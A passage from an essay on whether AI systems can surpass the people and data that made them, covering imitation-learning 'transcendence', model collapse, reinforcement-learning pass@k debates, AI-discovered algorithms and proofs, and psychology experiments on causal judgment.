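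The study suggests that some of what AlphaZero learned was not brute calculation and that people can understand it. But four people is a very small sample, and solving selected positions better isn't the same as winning more games. The study also doesn't show that people could learn all that AlphaZero has learned. A concept too complicated for a grandmaster to learn might still help the program win.

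The result is awkward for anyone who uses the causal adequacy principle against machines. If teachers can pass on only what they have, and these grandmasters learned something new about chess from AlphaZero, then AlphaZero had chess knowledge that the grandmasters lacked. A defender of the principle could trace that knowledge back to DeepMind's engineers, but the engineers needed a new method to find it in their own program.

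## Language models and the people who wrote their training text

AlphaZero learned chess without human games to copy, but large language models begin by learning to imitate text written almost entirely by people. This gives the causal adequacy principle a modern form, the idea of an imitation ceiling, that a model that learns to imitate people can't be better than they are.

A model that imitated only one person would be roughly limited to that person's ability. A perfect copy of a chess player who loses half his games would lose half of them too. But a language model imitates millions of people, so "better than they are" could mean better than each of them or better than all of them together, and a model could be the first without being the second.

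### Beating every source

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give an exact definition. Suppose experts f₁ to fₖ produce the training data, and h is the model that fits all of it best. Let R be the average score on some set of test questions. The model shows *transcendence* if

R(h) > max(R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(fₖ))

The right-hand side is the score of the best single expert on the whole test. A model can therefore transcend its sources without correctly answering any question that all of them got wrong.

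One way a language model can outperform the experts who wrote its training text is for their errors to cancel. Suppose three advisers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

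A language model can do something similar to holding a vote among its sources. For each question, it learns how often they gave each answer, and a setting called the temperature controls how it uses those frequencies. At temperature 1, it chooses each answer about as often as its sources did, so it makes mistakes about as often as they did. Near temperature 0, it always gives the most common answer.

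Abreu and colleagues tested this on a network of facts about fictional people and places, which the model couldn't have learned elsewhere. Each of 100 simulated experts knew a random fifth of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. The experts wrote paragraphs stating both their true and their false beliefs. A small language model trained on these paragraphs completed more than 80% of the facts correctly.

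This is possible, even though about 80 of the 100 experts were wrong about any given fact, because they were wrong in different ways. If 20 experts name the right city and the others spread their answers over dozens of wrong ones, the right city is still the most common answer.

The method needs a low temperature, enough experts, and independent errors. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. With too few experts, the wrong answers don't spread out enough for the right one to get the most votes. If all three advisers learned from the same bad textbook, they will be wrong together, and polling them is no better than asking one. When many people share a misconception, a model at low temperature may repeat it more consistently than they do.

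The idea of transcendence comes from an earlier chess study, *Transcendence* (2024). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models on the written moves of online games, without a board or the rules. They left out games by players above a certain rating. Near temperature 0, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

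A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers found that these players' moves varied less. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, so better players seem to have more of their errors in common.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert if every expert is equally likely to answer every question. The imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do on average, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's.

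A model can also outscore the experts it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 70%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote the rest, a model that imitates them will be right about law 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. If the same holds for cryptography, the model will score 86% overall, even at temperature 1. If both had written equally about everything, it would score 70%. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, models reached nearly perfect accuracy in this way although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This required many experts who wrote mostly about what they knew.

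A model can also combine knowledge from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. One expert might know which city a woman was born in, and another might know who governs that city, while neither knows who governs the woman's birthplace. A model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step was then a fact that at least one expert knew.

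In these experiments, the principle is false if the cause is taken to be any single source, but it is plausible if the cause is all the sources together, since even the combined answers follow from facts that somebody supplied. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert, and Abreu and colleagues say their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

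### Copies of copies

Even if a model's output can be better than its sources, training each new model on the previous one's output can make the models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on what the first one wrote, and so on. Given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline *model collapse*.

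When each model learns only from the previous model's text, rare facts disappear first. If one sentence in 100 mentions a fact and the next model learns from a sample of 100 sentences, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing from one generation's text, later generations have no way to learn it, which is an instance of the data processing inequality. Each model also adds its own mistakes, which the next one copies.

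The usual reply is that developers don't have to discard the human text. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues mathematically analyzed a simple case, fitting a straight-line formula to noisy data. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last, reaching 20 times its first value after 20 generations. When the new data is instead added to everything that came before, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. However, Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in their mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

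By 2026, developers routinely trained language models on the models' own output. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as central to training language models for mathematics and programming. The model learns from its own attempts after a checker has marked them. Collapse remains a danger when models learn from unchecked output and human text drops out of the training data, but this doesn't mean that a copy must always be worse than its original.

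Physicists have a related question, because they often train a generative model on a small number of expensive simulations and then use it to produce many more. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, explain when the generated samples carry more than the training sample did. They call this *amplification* and measure it by

G = n_equiv / n_train

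Here n_train is the number of examples the model learned from, and n_equiv is the number of real examples that would match the true distribution as closely as the model's output does when we generate as many samples as we like. If a model learned from 1,000 simulated collisions and its output is as accurate as 5,000 real ones, G is 5.

Diefenbacher and colleagues explain how this is possible with an example of ten data points scattered along a parabola. We could estimate where the curve is lowest by taking the lowest of the ten points, but we'll usually get a much better estimate by fitting a parabola to all ten and calculating its minimum. The fit is more accurate because we know the curve is a parabola. A neural network relies on a weaker assumption, roughly that the true distribution is smooth, which helps only if it is correct.

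Amplification therefore has limits. A network can't learn a feature that is too fine to show up in its training data, so physicists can't use the network to multiply measurements that may contain unknown effects. Someone who already knew the curve was a parabola would gain nothing by fitting a parabola to generated points instead of the original ten.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

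After imitation training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems several times each and a computer checks its answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, points out that the model can find by chance a strategy that no human example contains, and is then "no longer bounded by the demonstrator". Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether this happens or whether the training only makes the model more reliable at what the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, could already do.

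To settle the question, many of them use a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which problems are within the model's reach at all. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Two imaginary models show how much the choice of k matters. An erratic model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a steady model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

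| Attempts (k) | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning makes models less erratic. Across tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better when allowed few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The base model was also quite likely to produce the solutions that the trained models gave.

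Later results support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, but the base model solved all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why*, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

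Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small model on 120 competition problems. Training raised its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.3% to 19.8%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.4%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, and replaced a word or part of a word with the trained model's choice only where the two models' top choices differed. These replacements changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% on its own.

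The remaining choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed places, its accuracy fell by more than half. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone. So training had taught the model something useful about when to do what, though pass@256 didn't show it.

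Other researchers think pass@k is the wrong measure. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models often reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and that hundreds of attempts give them many chances to be lucky. When the researchers counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model did better than the base model at every k they tried, up to 1,024. They relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, but checked some of its judgments by hand.

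Luck can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for 24. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by accident.

A better explanation of the conflicting results comes from how the training works. In a common version, the program scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem:

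advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards the successes. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it cannot solve.

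Cai and colleagues addressed this by showing the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at or just past its limit, before each round of reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 9.8 points above the base models' score, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain must come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can acquire new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions, as the causal adequacy principle would lead us to expect. But their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been through reinforcement learning, so we would still have to explain where its abilities came from.

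In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided teachers by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. During imitation training, the models saw only problems with two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning didn't improve pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve. But when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which they solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, and they improved on still longer problems. Practising on problems that were far too hard didn't help.

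The most disputed question is whether a model that has two skills can learn to combine them. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 23451 and then 53451. All three models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the test problems that required both. After reinforcement learning, two of them still solved none. The third improved from 0% to 48%, and Qu found that this was because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once by chance before the reinforcement learning.

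After Qu showed one of the unsuccessful models 100 worked combinations, the same reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 6% to 45% and its pass@64 from 18% to 48%. *Select and Improve* (2026) also reports that models extended short combinations to longer ones, but learned nothing if they had seen no combinations. Qu describes an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues that had seemed to show that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they had learned only separately. Perhaps their models, like Qu's third one, sometimes succeeded by accident.

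Results on more natural problems are mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used reinforcement learning to train models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles than they had practised on, using arrangements they hadn't met in training. On *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, training made models much better at separate skills, but their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

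So reinforcement learning can extend what a model does, but only by building on successes the model already sometimes has. Natural selection has the same limit, since it can't favour a variation that never occurs. Most of these studies used models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and a larger model given more attempts will have more accidental successes to build on.

Even if Yue and colleagues were right about every model, the imitation ceiling wouldn't follow, because they compare a trained model with its base model, not with the people who wrote the training text. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts might do so by a method that none of those people used, and reinforcement learning could then make the model use that method regularly. In most of these experiments somebody already knew the answer, because the checker compared the model's result with a stored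 solution. But a program that checks proofs needs no stored solution, and it can approve a proof that nobody has written before.

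## Systems that found new algorithms and proofs, 2022 to 2026

A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, so it can verify a proof that nobody has written before. Many other results are much easier to check than to find. Since 2022, researchers have paired automatic checkers with programs that generate candidates, and some of these systems have found algorithms and proofs that nobody knew. Usually, the generator proposes candidates, the checker scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

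### AlphaTensor and FunSearch

One of the first results concerned matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Computers multiply them constantly, especially to run neural networks. Each entry in the product of two 2×2 matrices, A and B, is a sum of two products. The top-right entry, for example, is

c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

There are four entries, so the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven, by adding and subtracting entries before multiplying. Two of his seven products are

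m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

If we add m₃ and m₅, the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel and leave c₁₂. This takes two multiplications, the same as computing c₁₂ directly, but Strassen's method reuses m₃ for the bottom-right entry and m₅ for the top-left one. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications into a game for AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products make up the answer. Each move stands for one multiplication and subtracts a pattern from the table. When only zeros remain, the list of moves is a correct method, and a shorter game means fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices in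 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method that multiplies 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's.

FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in December 2023, used a language model as the generator. One of its problems resembles the card game Set, in which each card has four features and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest number of cards that can be laid out without any three forming a set. With four features, the answer is 20. With eight, the answer is unknown, but FunSearch found a layout of 512 cards, when the largest known before had 496.

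The language model wrote short functions that gave every card a priority, rather than choosing the cards directly. A fixed, human-written program then went through the cards in order of priority, adding each one that didn't complete a set. A function's score was the number of cards added. Because the functions were short, the researchers could read them. In a related problem, they noticed a symmetry by doing so and used it to narrow the search.

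### 48 multiplications instead of 49

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, changes whole programs instead of a single function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares its loop to natural selection, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

1. People write instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
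2. The system puts some of the programs found so far into a prompt.
3. A language model writes modified versions of them.
4. The system runs the new versions, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs join the collection, which also keeps some variety. The loop then returns to step 2.

This is a two-stage selection like Ashby's, since people choose the test and the test chooses the programs.

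In the work on matrices, the programs in the loop searched for methods of multiplying by adjusting a large set of numbers until they described a correct method. The evaluator ran each program and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it had reached. People supplied a standard search program to start from, and AlphaEvolve changed how that program chose its first numbers, measured its errors and corrected them. One of the resulting programs found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications.

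A method with 48 multiplications consists of 2,304 coefficients. A computer can check it in a moment by calculating what the coefficients produce and comparing the results with 4,096 required values. Nobody had found such coefficients in the 56 years since Strassen's paper.

That claim needs a qualification, because Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that takes only 46 multiplications. But Waksman's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which holds for numbers but not for matrices in general, so it can't be used when the entries are themselves smaller matrices, or blocks. The 48-multiplication method does work on blocks, so it can be applied five times over to multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices in 48⁵ ≈ 255 million multiplications, about 10% fewer than Strassen's 49⁵ ≈ 282 million. People also understood the result well enough to improve it. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément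 Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it into a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

None of AlphaEvolve's designers knew the 48-multiplication method, so it is another counterexample to the designer reading. But AlphaEvolve's users can contribute a great deal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months on the goals and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, partly because some requirements only became clear once they saw results. The scoring has to be right because the loop selects for anything that scores well. For example, if an evaluator ignores very small gaps between points, the search may pile the points on top of each other.

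OpenAI's systems have since gone much further. Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by 8 with the ordinary method, 7 with Strassen's and about 6.9 with the 48-multiplication method. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that multiplies it by only about 4.8, which means the running time grows as n^2.25. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on the limits of computation, reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that in November OpenAI proved that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. He had long doubted colleagues who were sure the true exponent was 2, but he had not expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

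### AlphaProof

In the matrix problem, a method with 50 multiplications is a step towards one with 49. Proofs are harder to score, because one wrong step makes a proof invalid. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, only accepts or rejects them.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, learned to write proofs in Lean by reinforcement learning. Like the language models that learned nothing from problems they never solved, it could not learn from a problem when every attempt failed. It therefore generated variations on hard problems, solved the easier ones and learned from those. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It needed up to three days, and people had first translated the problems into Lean.

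The people who set those problems already had solutions. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous problems that nobody had solved.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of AI agents answered yes, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

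OpenAI began work on 1 September 2026 after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems. Its researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the open problems, a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion). The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on this problem, and OpenAI executives put the cost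 in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

People chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and helped ideas to spread, but they didn't supply the solution. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, with enormous forces that cancel precisely enough to leave the outside force smooth. OpenAI can describe it in these terms, so people understand at least its general idea.

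Whether someone else supplied the method is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on similar problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) asks whether OpenAI's models could have used the pair's data.

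OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, but says that its own agents solved the version without one and that the proofs differ significantly. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

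The dispute affects both credit and the total-cause reading. If the method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, people had supplied more of the total cause than OpenAI thought. The designer reading would still fail, since they didn't work for OpenAI and, by OpenAI's account, hadn't yet solved Navier–Stokes. The rumour was also part of the cause because it persuaded OpenAI to try, although it was apparently an exaggerated account of the Euler result.

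### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them one by one soon takes too long. Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that even the best method must take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If c were 1/10, for instance, every ten extra variables would double the minimum time.

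In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that refute the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". OpenAI's agents produced roughly nine thousand times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation of the algorithm.

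"No human input" describes only the run. People posed the problem, trained the model and wrote much of the mathematics in the paper's 92 references, so they were part of the total cause. But nobody knew such an algorithm existed. The paper's page carries the label "Human understanding: some parts", and it's hard to see how Anthropic's staff could have put an algorithm into Claude that they didn't fully understand even after reading it.

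Other people soon understood the argument. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell posted a simpler proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recommends in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow also explains that the result changes little in practice. For example, it gives no faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

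Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The model discovered something about which algorithms are possible, but this didn't make it or anyone else better at solving real 3-SAT problems.

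### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had asked whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. They showed that it can't if a certain claim about formulas is true. The formulas take inputs that are 0 or 1, and their values always lie between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example:

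f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The *influence* of an input is the average squared change in f when we flip it. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02, and x₂ has the same influence. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a formula varies a lot and multiplies only a few inputs together at a time, at least one input must have a substantial influence, however many inputs there are. If this is true, an ordinary computer can predict a quantum computer's output by reading the most influential inputs first.

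The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system that used a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and the proof checker Lean verified it. People had supplied the conjecture, its connection with quantum computing, and several earlier ideas that the proof uses. They also built the system around the model, although Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much that system contributed.

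Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved a special case in August. They read the full proof and wrote an exposition that experts can follow. Aaronson, whose name is on the conjecture, hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote about it in November. He thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture with some more years of work. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody, including him, had a proof when the system found one.

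### Proofs that people can't yet follow

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of them so far. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

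The fault may lie partly in the writing. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) points out that people write confusing proofs too, and that Fortnow gave up on fully understanding some celebrated ones. As a graduate student, he once checked every step of a proof but couldn't explain the idea behind it. Lean likewise confirms a proof's steps without providing the idea. A person can therefore know that a machine's result is correct without understanding why.

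The systems have also left many problems unsolved. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received for the October release. In late November, Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, but P versus NP was still open in early December. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow argues that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't invent on its own. He may be right, but he also admits that in 2022 he didn't imagine that AI would find proofs itself within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

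### Record curves from an old idea

The search for record elliptic curves supports Fortnow's view better than the proofs do. An elliptic curve is given by an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to find all the solutions that are fractions, except for at most a finite number. High ranks are rare. The Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and 18 years passed before he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29.

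In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple, though both knew the field well. By November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, people using AI had searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32.

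All the record curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface in the right way. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb told Quanta that "the geometric object that makes these records possible was constructed by a human". Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part in the AI search, has since found several other surfaces that work similarly well. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find a rank-32 curve, thinks settling this would take a "genuine new idea".

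These curves don't support the designer reading, because no person had them and Elkies didn't build Claude. They do show how a machine can set a record by searching further with a person's idea. The missing idea isn't evidence that people have something machines lack, because, as Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes observed, there is no sign that any human has it either.

### Machines that improve machine learning

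If AI systems can find better algorithms, they may be able to improve the algorithms that produce AI systems. AlphaEvolve has already done this on a small scale. It found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which reduced their training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its programs, so it sped up the training of the models that its own successors would use.

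*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a system that went further by developing a rule for adjusting a reinforcement learning program's weights. People had designed the best earlier rules, including those behind AlphaZero. In this system, the rule was a second neural network that took in a program's predictions, actions and rewards and produced the targets towards which the program should adjust. Many programs learned video games under this rule, and the system changed the second network so that later programs would score higher.

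The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games, including the one used by MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that David Silver, one of the researchers, had helped design. It also beat several leading rules on games not used in the search. People had supplied the games, the scores and the general form of the rule. They had also let the programs make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, to allow for unexpected results. They later found that some of these predictions changed just before important events such as a reward, so they understood part of what the rule had learned.

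Here a machine produced a learning rule that outperforms its makers' own in their field. The machine doesn't keep improving itself, though, because people designed the procedure that adjusted the second network, and the new rule didn't improve that procedure. Repeated self-improvement would also require each gain to help produce the next, and a single 1% saving doesn't show that another will follow.

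OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work of the company's researchers more generally and estimates how often its agents completed tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

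The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so any change in the rates could be partly due to a change in what they ask the agents to do.

Unlike the mathematical results, these figures measure how often an agent did a job that a researcher could have done in an afternoon or a day, so even a rate of 100% wouldn't show that the agents could do research beyond their makers' ability. Such a rate would still matter, because OpenAI could run thousands of these agents at once, as it did on Navier–Stokes, and the resulting system might exceed its designers even if no single agent did.

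## Why the principle seems obvious: experiments on how people judge causes

The causal adequacy principle felt obvious to Descartes. Programs that outplay their makers show that this feeling can mislead us about designers, so we need another explanation of why people have it. Mill attributed the feeling to a fallacy, the belief that causes must resemble their effects. Psychologists have since tested how people judge causes and found several habits that could make the principle seem obvious. These habits don't show that the principle is false, since a habit can also lead to true beliefs.

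### Passing properties on

A muddy boot leaves mud on the carpet, and a hot iron warms a shirt. The psychologist Peter White calls this *property transmission*, the tendency of a cause to pass some of its own properties to the thing it acts on. In *Property transmission* (2009), he proposes that people see so many such cases that they come to use the pattern as a rule of thumb about causes in general. They learn that other factors often interfere, but they fall back on the rule when they don't know what those factors are. If White is right, the rule should be especially tempting with machine learning, because few people know what happens inside a program while it learns.

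White uses the hypothesis to explain a wide range of other findings. One is magical contagion, as when someone refuses to wear a murderer's freshly washed sweater. Another is the tendency to predict that extreme results will repeat, such as that the top scorer in one exam will also come top in the next. Each finding has other possible explanations, so they are only indirect evidence for the hypothesis.

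In a conference poster, *Causal property transfer*, Schwitzgebel, Strickland and Hafri (2026) report a more direct test, with six experiments and 869 participants. In the basic version, people watched one object hit another and set it moving. One of the objects changed colour on contact, and people had to respond if the new colour matched a target. They were faster and more accurate when the struck object took on the colour of the object that hit it than when the new colour didn't match the other object's, or when the first object took on the colour of the second. A delay between the contact and the colour change disrupted the effect. The researchers found similar results for shape, but only when the change was physically plausible.

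This expectation resembles formal containment, in which the cause has the same property as the effect. But the principle is stronger, because it concerns what must happen and not just what usually happens. Someone who is slow to notice that a red ball has turned a blue one green may still think it possible.

People also tend to attribute an effect mostly to one object. *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?* describes an experiment in which one object acted on another and changed its features. The change depended on both objects, but participants more readily attributed it to the one that acted. Similarly, when one billiard ball hits another, we say that the moving ball made the still one move, not that the still ball slowed the moving one.

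This habit makes people more likely to adopt the designer reading than the total-cause reading. Buro acted, while the computer, the rules of Othello and the practice games look like things he acted on. Anyone who gives him all the credit, and also expects causes to pass on their own properties, will conclude that Logistello can't play better than he does.

### Big causes for big effects

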